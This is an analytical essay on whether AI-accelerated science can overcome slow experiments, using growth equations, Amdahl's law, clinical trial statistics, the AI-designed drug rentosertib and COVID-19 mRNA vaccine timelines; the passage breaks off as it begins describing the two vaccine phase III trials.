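# Can AI-driven science outpace slow experiments such as phase III clinical trials?

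## The case for a scientific explosion and the objection from slow experiments

A scientific explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up discovery many times over, fitting, for example, a century of progress into a decade. Some philosophers and heads of AI companies expect one to begin soon after AI systems can do the thinking that human scientists now do. The usual objection is that much of science consists of waiting, which better reasoning would not obviously shorten. Biologists wait for cells to divide, chemists for furnaces to heat and cool, physicists for accelerators to produce enough collisions, and doctors for patients to get better or worse.

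Clinical trials are the standard example of a slow experiment. Before doctors may prescribe a new drug, its maker normally has to test it on people in three rounds, and the last, phase III, can take several years. Most of that time is spent finding patients and watching them. If every treatment has to go through such trials, a million AI researchers might invent drugs much faster than anyone could find out whether the drugs work.

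### The argument for an explosion

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will be able to do the cognitive work of research as well as the best human scientists.
2. Companies can copy such systems, run them faster than people think and run more of them every year, so total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has.
3. Research effort drives discovery.
4. So decades of scientific progress will fit into a few years.

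In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, put numbers on these steps. They estimate that the effective number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the stock of hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, which compares percentage increases (2,400% against 4%). Measured by doubling time, AI research effort would still grow about 80 times as fast, since on these figures it would double about every eleven weeks, while human research effort doubles about every eighteen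 years.

More researchers do not bring proportionally more discoveries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with an equation from growth economics:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of technology, A is its present level, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress only about thirtyfold. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With researchers growing 4% a year, the equation gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which serves as the normal pace.

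For science to progress ten times faster over a decade, research effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year to keep ahead of the rising difficulty, reaching roughly 620 times today's level. If effort rose smoothly instead, it would have to double about once a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider a cautious scenario, in which companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. According to the equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

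The argument therefore has a very large margin, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use to answer the objection from experiments. They raise the required increase in thinking by another factor of ten, to about 10,000-fold, and note that even the cautious scenario exceeds it. Whether that is generous depends on whether more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. A large enough surplus of thinking will suffice if each missing experiment takes a growing but finite amount of thinking to replace, but no surplus will suffice if more thinking eventually stops helping without new data. The historical record is too limited to settle this, because the effective number of researchers rose only about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, and the cautious scenario extrapolates from that to a ten-millionfold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a note that the case "no longer seems clear" if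 useful parallel work runs out.

Their claim also concerns technology as a whole. They point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could advance enough to bring average progress to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They expect drug development to speed up less than other fields, so the average is a poor guide to when a cure will arrive.

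Dario Amodei made the bolder forecast for medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has an interest in the matter, though he is also a former biologist. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, direct laboratory equipment and people, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that with such a system, biology and medicine would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

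He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, because the same few people keep making them, often on small budgets, and because many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

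The CRISPR example is good but relies on hindsight. In the 1980s nothing distinguished CRISPR from the other oddities of bacterial genetics, and a smarter biologist would still have needed experiments to tell which of them mattered. Better evidence is that a few people make discovery after discovery, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or patience. Neither observation bears much on the years between a discovery and an approved treatment.

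AI research labour in 2026 falls well short of what the argument needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company's staff merged in May, and that the speedup its models achieved on a fixed training program rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year. The models remain much weaker at choosing which problems to work on. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated Anthropic's pace of development at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), with models serving mainly as assistants. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate that each extra point on a standard capability index has raised AI research productivity by about 9%, while self-sustaining acceleration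 would require 15%. Two of them call this calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026).

Even if AI could supply any amount of research labour at any speed, people would still disagree about whether a shortage of such labour is what limits discovery.

### Thinkism and the limits of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly stated the objection early and clearly in *Thinkism*. He was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to transform the world almost at once. In one scenario he quotes, the AI solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins by email and two days later has the beginnings of a working nanotechnology. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that people who expect more confuse intelligence with work. His term "thinkism" means the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking hard enough about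 them.

Kelly has two reasons. First, the necessary information is missing. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Second, new information takes time to gather, because experiments on living things run at the speed of metabolism. As he puts it, "Thinkism may be instant for a super AI, but experimental results are not instant."

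A reader commenting on Kelly's repost of the essay argued that simulations can take the place of experiments, since biologists and astrophysicists already try things out on digital copies of the systems they study. Kelly had anticipated this objection, writing that someone has to check the simulation against the real thing, which sets the pace of the checking. He is right about that, but a simulation can still save a lot of time if one slow round of testing establishes that it is reliable for thousands of later cases. It saves little if every new case needs its own check. Others reply that a better reasoner could learn more from fewer observations, which would reduce the need for experiments without removing it.

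In *Thinkism*, Kelly has no doubt that a super AI would speed up science, and he hopes the speed-up will be significant, but he denies that discoveries will come instantly. A century of progress in ten years would not be instant, so one could accept nearly everything in the essay and still expect a scientific explosion.

Amodei rejects both the idea of an overnight transformation, on grounds much like Kelly's, and the idea that greater intelligence would add very little. He proposes asking instead about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from more or better thinking when everything else stays fixed. The phrase comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five factors that can similarly limit the gains from intelligence.

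The first factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, chemical reactions and conversations with people run at their own pace, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. The second is the need for data, for which he uses the same example as Kelly: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a huge increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include laws, clinical trial rules, habits, and the requirement that researchers not harm their subjects. The last is physical laws, the only factor he treats as absolute.

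Amodei expects the other obstacles to become less limiting with time. Greater intelligence might lead to a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, a bigger accelerator, or better ways of running trials. This seems right, but it makes the forecast vague, since it allows for a way around almost any obstacle at some unstated date. Amodei himself says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

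Kelly and Amodei therefore disagree less than they seem to. Kelly accepts acceleration, and Amodei accepts what he calls an "unavoidable constant delay", but they disagree about how long that delay is. Amodei thinks that a drug could go from start to finish in about a year and that scientists would need "a few tries" to get things right. Kelly expects a goal like greatly extended life to take many generations of experiments on living organisms, even before any on humans. Those experiments may not fit into a decade, whereas a few one-year tries easily would.

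### Latency, throughput and Amdahl's law

Latency is the calendar time that one experiment or project takes from start to result. Throughput is the number of results that arrive per year. A research institute that starts one four-year trial every January gets one result a year from the fifth year on. If it starts a hundred trials every January instead, its throughput rises to a hundred results a year, but its latency is still four years. The latency of one trial may be all that matters to a patient with a fast-growing cancer, but the pace of medicine as a whole depends heavily on throughput.

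Adding trials speeds up research only if they can run in parallel. Often they cannot, because researchers must finish one experiment before they can design the next, a constraint called serial dependence. If a problem takes five rounds of experiments to solve, one-year experiments solve it in five years and four-year experiments in twenty, however many laboratories are added. The work finishes sooner only if the rounds are shorter or fewer are needed. AI could conceivably achieve both, for example by getting more out of each experiment, but it would have to do so for that particular problem.

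This explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year, even though the first requires at least as much progress per year. It would need enormous parallel effort, which his AI researchers could supply. But 100 years of progress in one year would require animal experiments and new instruments to work the first time, because there would be no time for a second attempt.

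For the effect of slow steps on a single project there is a formula, Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for programs running on several processors. Take the original duration of the project as 1. Let p be the share of that time that someone manages to speed up, and s the factor by which they speed it up. The untouched share still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated share now takes p/s, so the project as a whole runs faster by a factor of

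S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half the work 100 times faster, the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, so the project takes slightly more than half as long. Speeding up the same half by a factor of a million would barely improve on this, because the other half would still take as long as before.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 100 times faster | Ceiling if that share took no time |
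|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

Making a century of scientific progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. For a project with a fixed series of steps, AI would have to speed up the steps that take more than 90% of the calendar time, and make them at least ten times faster.

Anthropic's staff describe running into this themselves. Once Claude was producing much more code, human review became the new bottleneck. They apply the same reasoning to medicine, observing that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Anthropic study, researchers spend 28.6% of their working time collecting data, which accounts for only 11.5% of their research sessions with Claude. If AI made everything else instantaneous and left data collection unchanged, Amdahl's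 law would cap the speed-up at about 3.5 times. This rough estimate is based on working hours, and a biologist whose cells need a week to grow does other things in the meantime, so waiting could take up a much larger share of calendar time. On the other hand, robots might take over some of the data collection.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but scientists can change the list. They can overlap two sequential steps, drop one, or replace a slow measurement with a quick one. The law also applies only to how long one project takes, and does not limit how many projects can run in parallel. If slow steps take up a large share of a project's time, that is therefore strong evidence against curing a particular disease ten times faster, but much weaker evidence against finding ten times as many cures a year.

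### What a clinical trial involves

After laboratory and animal tests, drug developers need permission to try a compound on people. In phase I they give it to a small group, typically a few dozen people and often healthy volunteers. They raise the dose step by step from a low level to learn which doses people tolerate and how long the drug stays in the body. This usually takes some months. In phase II they look for early signs of benefit and settle on a dose, using several dozen to a few hundred patients who have the disease. This takes from some months to about two years. Phase III is meant to prove the benefit in a large group, commonly several hundred to several thousand patients, and often lasts between one and four years. The phases are serially dependent, since phase I supplies the safe dose range for phase II and phase II supplies the dose for phase III.

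Phase III trials and many phase II trials have a control group of patients who receive a placebo (a dummy treatment) or the best existing drug. Many illnesses improve or worsen on their own, and patients often feel better simply because someone is treating them, so a doctor who sees only treated patients cannot tell what the drug did. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random so that the groups are alike in everything except the treatment. Where possible, they also keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

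Before the trial starts, the researchers fix its endpoint, the outcome they will measure to decide whether the treatment works. In a cancer trial this might be how long patients live. The endpoint strongly affects how long the trial takes to produce a result, because finding out whether a drug keeps people alive for five years takes at least five years. Sometimes researchers instead measure a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as bone density that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as fractures. This can save years if the marker tracks the outcome.

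The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on the effect size, or how much difference the treatment makes compared with the control. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is that each group needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation among patients. This allows a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. A drug with a d of 0.5 needs around 64 patients per group, and a drug with a fifth of that effect needs around 1,600.

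Amodei relies on this relationship when he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, and that it takes a huge study to weigh one against the other. If AI designed much better drugs, trials could be smaller and regulators could decide more easily. The statistics support this argument for measuring benefit, but less so for safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works, and a harm that takes three years to appear won't show up sooner in a larger trial.

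AI could shorten the cognitive work in a trial, which includes designing the study, choosing the hospitals, writing the documents and analysing the results. It could only partly speed up the search for suitable patients, because software can search medical records quickly but the patients still have to exist, qualify and agree to take part. Dosing and follow-up consist entirely of waiting.

After phase III, the company sends its data to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. Reviewers check the analysis and the manufacturing and judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within about ten months of accepting a standard application, or about six for a priority one. Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds needless delay to trials. Faster reading and checking could cut the review to a fraction of its current length, which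 would save months from a process that commonly takes most of a decade from the first human dose.

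## Rentosertib: a drug designed with AI and tested at the usual pace

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, the drug's developer, used AI both to choose the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. Doctors in Beijing gave it to the first phase III patient in September 2026, so nearly every step from idea to final trial now has a known date.

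Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that his company gets from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

### Choosing the target and designing the molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, their target. A company that picks the wrong target may not find out until phase II, years later. In 2019 Insilico searched for an IPF target with PandaOmics, its software for ranking genes by how likely they are to drive a disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2024) describes the method. The software combined molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers,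 grant applications and trial records. Insilico's staff restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for novel targets that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier work tying TNIK to several of the signals that drive scarring, including an experiment in which a TNIK blocker suppressed a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator of the phase III trial, therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis (Insilico Medicine press release, 2026). The new idea was to treat IPF by blocking TNIK, and the software helped Insilico pick out the clues already in the literature.

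The design work also started from experiments by other researchers, who had published crystal structures of TNIK with two earlier inhibitors attached. Insilico's chemists chose the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP, a standard choice for kinases, and specified some of the contacts a new molecule should make there. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit. The chemists synthesized some of them. Several bound TNIK strongly but would have been poor drugs because liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, they interfered with the enzymes that clear other medicines, and they hardly dissolved. More laboratory work on these faults led to rentosertib. In mice with artificially scarred lungs, two weeks of treatment left less than half as much scarring as in untreated animals.

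Insilico chose rentosertib as its preclinical candidate, the molecule it would prepare for human trials, in February 2021. The company's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* puts this 18 months after the software identified TNIK, but Zhavoronkov has also dated the identification to the end of 2019, which would make the gap about 14 months. The typical industry time is three to five years according to a review article, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, and two and a half to four years according to Insilico's *AI Meets IPF*, which says that the company now averages 13 months.

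Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18 months is the company's own figure. No other team worked on the same problem without AI, so the time saved is measured against an industry average that includes harder projects and less hurried companies. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts a complaint that the much-quoted timeline for an earlier project, which designed drugs against the kinase DDR1, left out the time spent developing the model. That complaint would be fair for a company's first drug but weaker for its twentieth, because the software only has to be built once.

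In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico describes rentosertib's target and design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". The *Nature Biotechnology* paper supports a more modest and, I think, more believable account, in which people framed each search, software proposed answers, and chemists and biologists tested and fixed them. AI seems to have saved time, though how much is uncertain.

### What the early trials found

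Insilico began human testing in 2021 with a tiny intravenous dose, followed by phase I trials in New Zealand and China. In the New Zealand trial, 78 healthy volunteers took either a single dose or a daily dose for a week, and they tolerated the drug well. By the company's count, it reached phase I 30 months after starting to look for a target.

Phase IIa was the first test in patients. Doctors at 22 Chinese hospitals gave 71 people with IPF either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. This capacity falls as the lungs scar. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports the results from *Nature Medicine*. The 18 patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average (95% confidence interval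 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6).

An improvement is unusual in a disease that normally only gets worse, but the drug's benefit has to be judged by the difference between the groups, which is about 119 mL. Combining the two published intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 mL for that difference, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit and, just barely, with none. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the gain statistically significant "versus placebo", but the interval that excludes zero only compares patients on 60 mg with their own starting values. By the rule of thumb of 16/d² patients per group, detecting an effect this large requires about 37 patients in each group, twice as many as the trial had.

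The measurement is also noisy. Two patients' readings differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, several times the effect the researchers were looking for. Insilico reran the analysis without those two patients. The company's headline result comes from the best of three doses, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is.

The trial provides even less evidence about safety. In a summary of the results, Xu's hospital reports "no serious safety issues" (PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025)), but according to AJMC, seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The difference could easily be due to chance or to events unrelated to the drug, but 35 people are too few to rule out harm.

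Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the trial, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that Insilico had relied on the same biological pathways, kinds of data and animal tests as the rest of the industry, which had "failed to produce a new therapeutic in 14 years", mostly because drugs failed in later trials. He also asked why rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients already taking one of the two existing IPF drugs. Insilico reads the same data more favourably and sees a similar trend with and without those drugs. Neither reading is secure, because each subgroup contains only a few patients.

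### Where the years in phase III go

The phase III trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and give each one rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. If all goes well, Xu expects approval three to four years after the trial starts.

The year of treatment is a quarter to a third of that span. Even if every other delay vanished, this stage would run only three to four times faster, well short of the tenfold speed-up that a century of progress in a decade requires. The calendar that Insilico presented in July, as Proffitt reports it, shows what makes up the rest:

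| Step | Planned dates | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | 54% |
| Treating the last recruit for a year | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 | 25% |
| Analysing the results | to December 2029 | 1 | 2% |
| Preparing the application | to March 2030 | 3 | 6% |
| Regulatory review | to September 2030 | 6 | 13% |

Recruitment takes up more than half of the time. The plan is for each centre to recruit one patient about every four months, somewhat slower than in phase IIa, when 22 centres recruited 71 patients in nine months. If IPF occurs as often in China as Ren and colleagues report for the United States (6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year), China has over 90,000 new cases annually. But it is hard to find patients who qualify, live near a participating hospital and will accept a year in which they may get a placebo.

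AI can help with part of this. *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (Unlu et al., 2025) reports a randomised comparison at a Boston hospital group, where staff screened about 4,500 patients' records for a heart failure trial, either by hand or with a language model. Staff using the model enrolled 35 patients, and those working by hand enrolled 19. If Insilico could speed up recruitment by the same factor, it would take 14 months instead of 26, and the whole stage would take three years instead of four. That may be optimistic, because the gain depends on how much of the delay comes from reading records.

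A company can also recruit faster by using more hospitals. The drought that Cruwys described ended in October 2025, when the FDA approved nerandomilast, an IPF drug from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim. Boehringer had tested it for 52 weeks on nearly 1,200 patients at more than 300 hospitals, and had its main result about two years after enrolling the first patient. Insilico plans to take more than a year longer, with a quarter as many patients. Money and organisation seem to explain most of the difference.

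Analysis, paperwork and review are the steps AI could speed up most, but together they take only ten months. Doing all three overnight would make the stage about 1.3 times faster. Insilico also uses AI to plan its trials. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026) mentions a program that predicts trial outcomes and helps to improve them. Such a program could help the company avoid some bad trials, but it has not visibly shortened this one, whose schedule would look ordinary for a drug found any other way.

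The table doesn't include the delay between phase IIa and phase III. The last phase IIa patient finished in August 2024, and the first phase III patient started 25 months later. In between, Insilico published its results, obtained a breakthrough designation from China's drug regulator (Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*) and listed its shares in Hong Kong. It is hard to tell from outside which of these, if any, held up the trial. But the gap was longer than the whole search for the drug, and none of it was needed to observe the drug's effects in patients.

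The gap might have been longer if Insilico had not skipped phase IIb in China, a larger trial that would normally have come next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Any company can save time this way if it is willing to proceed on thin evidence. The American phase IIa trial was still recruiting in mid-2025, when the Chinese results came out. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives its target as 60 patients. The drug and the software were the same in both countries, so the difference in speed must come from hospitals, patients and management.

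The project would take about 11 years, from the choice of TNIK in 2019 to approval in September 2030. If Insilico had needed the usual three to five years to find a candidate, the project would have taken 12.5 to 14.5 years. On these figures, AI would make the whole project 1.1 to 1.3 times faster.

The treatment periods in the three phases, however, add up to only about 15 months. Most of the eleven years is spent recruiting, preparing, negotiating and waiting between steps, which better tools and more money could shorten considerably. Still, 15 months is longer than the year or so that Amodei imagines for developing a drug from start to finish. To meet his figure, researchers would need a way to show in much less than a year that a drug slows a disease that progresses slowly.

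### The record of AI-designed drugs

One drug may be lucky or unlucky, so the table below draws on many. The usual benchmark comes from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, which tracked drug candidates between 2011 and 2020. The durations run until a drug moves to the next stage, so they include pauses between trials. The last column comes from Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which counted the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023.

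| Stage | Average duration | Success rate, all drugs | Success rate, AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | 80–90% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | about 40% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to say |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | too few to say |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 8% | unknown |

BIO's previous count, for 2006 to 2015, gave an overall rate of 9.6%, so people often quote 10%.

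If the higher success rates in phases I and II continued, and AI-discovered drugs did no better than others afterwards, about 18% of them would reach patients. That would more than double the number of new drugs from the same number of candidates, but it would not make any single drug arrive sooner.

The phase I figure is fairly solid and plausible, because software can screen out molecules that are likely to be toxic or that the body handles badly. The phase II figure rests on ten drugs, four of which succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. According to AJMC, Insilico's researchers concede in the *Nature Medicine* paper that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase II about as often as others. Phase II is where a drug fails if its target turns out not to matter, so AI seems so far to have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. Rentosertib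 is interesting partly because Insilico used AI for both.

Several drug candidates developed with AI have already failed. In 2023, BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than placebo against itching and inflammation. Recursion found a drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder by training software on images of cells. Brain scans in phase II were encouraging, but longer treatment did not confirm the early results, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. Rentosertib's result, which comes from 12 weeks of treatment in 18 people, could also fail to hold up. Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug that scientists found by using machine learning to analyse the behaviour of mice, failed two phase III trials in 2023.

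The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks an immune enzyme called TYK2. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. About 70% of patients in its main phase III trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Takeda. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that in a later trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target. The FDA has accepted zasocitinib for priority review and should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

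I would call zasocitinib good evidence for computational drug design but weak evidence for machine learning, so whether it counts as a win for AI depends on what one means by AI. BioSpace called the drug AI-designed in its headline, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, and a Takeda vice president told Dermatology Times that AI had let researchers design and screen many more compounds. But Schrödinger, the software company that worked with Nimbus on the design, mostly credits "physics-based technologies" in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024). These are chiefly simulations that calculate from the forces between atoms how tightly a molecule will bind, which a program can do without learning from examples.

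Its development wasn't quick either. Nimbus and Schrödinger began in 2016 by targeting the part of TYK2 that carries out the enzyme's chemical reaction, which is almost identical in three related enzymes. Schrödinger recounts that they later redirected their computations to a different part after other researchers published promising experimental data on it. If the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, it will have taken about eleven years, as long as Insilico expects rentosertib to take.

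### The claim of tenfold faster drug design

In 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster than current methods. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi write that the same speedup across the whole process, from idea to pharmacy, would cut development from 10 to 15 years to little more than one. They don't expect that, because AI does little to shorten the time it takes to prove that a drug works in patients.

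Epstein and Niazi give no measurement to support the number, and its plausibility depends on what "design" covers. Proposing a molecule ten times faster is quite plausible, but getting to a preclinical candidate ten times faster would be much harder, because chemists also have to make the molecules and test them in cells and animals. Insilico reports an average of 13 months, compared with its own estimate of two and a half to four years for the industry. That is a speed-up of 2.3 to 3.7 times, and the company has a strong incentive to report a high number.

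Earlier promises have also proved too optimistic. Jeb Keiper, the chief executive of Nimbus, recalls that the company first planned to spend $10 million and have five candidates in two years. It got one candidate in five years, for $50 million. Nimbus's experience is a reason to ask for data rather than dismiss the claim, because today's models are far more capable than the software it had then.

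In its strongest sense, the claim means that everything before the preclinical candidate runs ten times faster. A conventional project with four years of discovery and BIO's average of 10.5 years of trials and review would then take about 11 years instead of 14.5, which is 1.3 times faster. Rentosertib would gain even less, because Insilico had already cut discovery to 18 months. Reducing that to two months would bring approval forward from September 2030 to about May 2029.

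Faster design could matter more by producing more candidates. Insilico nominated nine between January and late August 2026, a company record. If all nine entered phase I, at BIO's average rates one or two would reach phase III, and each of those would have a slightly better than even chance of approval. Ten times as many candidates would mean perhaps seven approved drugs instead of fewer than one, if someone paid for ten times as many trials and found the patients. AI could reduce the number of trials needed by predicting which candidates will fail, but the phase II record doesn't yet show that it can.

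Faster design would also let researchers respond to a failure sooner, but only somewhat. Insilico chose TNIK in 2019 and had to wait until 2024 for the first sign of whether blocking it helps patients. With instant design, the wait would still have been about three and a half years, and a team that had chosen the wrong target would then have to start another round.

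## COVID-19 vaccines: designed in days, tested in months

Insilico took about five years to get from choosing rentosertib's target to the drug's first results in patients. In 2020, two vaccine projects went from the genome of a new virus to convincing phase III results in less than a year. Amodei cites these vaccines as evidence that trials go much faster when a treatment works very well.

Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Many older vaccines contain a killed or weakened virus, which the manufacturer has to grow. An mRNA vaccine contains only the instructions for one viral protein, wrapped in tiny droplets of fat. For COVID-19, that protein is the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. The patient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Once scientists know which protein they want,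 they can write the vaccine's sequence on a computer.

### From genome to authorisation

Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on their vaccine's sequence. Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020) reports that the company finished the first batch on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February after laboratory checks, and that the first volunteer was injected on 16 March. Moderna applied to the FDA for emergency use authorization on 30 November and received it on 18 December, according to *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*.

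| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first batch, preparing the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Testing in people | 16 March to 30 November | 259 | 76% |
| Regulatory review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

By Amdahl's law, designing the vaccine instantly would have made the project 0.6% faster. Even if every step except human testing had taken no time, the project would have run only 1.3 times as fast.

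The vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech has no single design date, because the companies started with four candidates and chose the one that produced good antibodies with milder side effects, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. Human testing began on 29 April, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. The companies applied for authorisation on 20 November, and RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, dates the authorisation to 11 December, 335 days after the genome was published. Testing took 205 of those days, or 61%. Some of that time should count as design, since the companies needed data from volunteers to choose between their candidates. Better models of the immune system might one day let researchers make such a choice before testing in people.

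Amodei writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months. That is right for Moderna's vaccine if one counts from the first injection to emergency authorisation, which has a lower legal standard than a full licence. For emergency authorisation, the law requires only that it be "reasonable to believe" that a product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks, although the FDA also required clear results from a phase III trial for these vaccines. Moderna received its full licence in January 2022, two years after the virus's genome was published.

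### The two phase III trials

Each company randomly assigned volunteers to two doses of vaccine or two of placebo, then counted how many fell ill with confirmed COVID-19. Pfizer and BioNTech counted cases from seven days after the second dose, and Moderna from fourteen.

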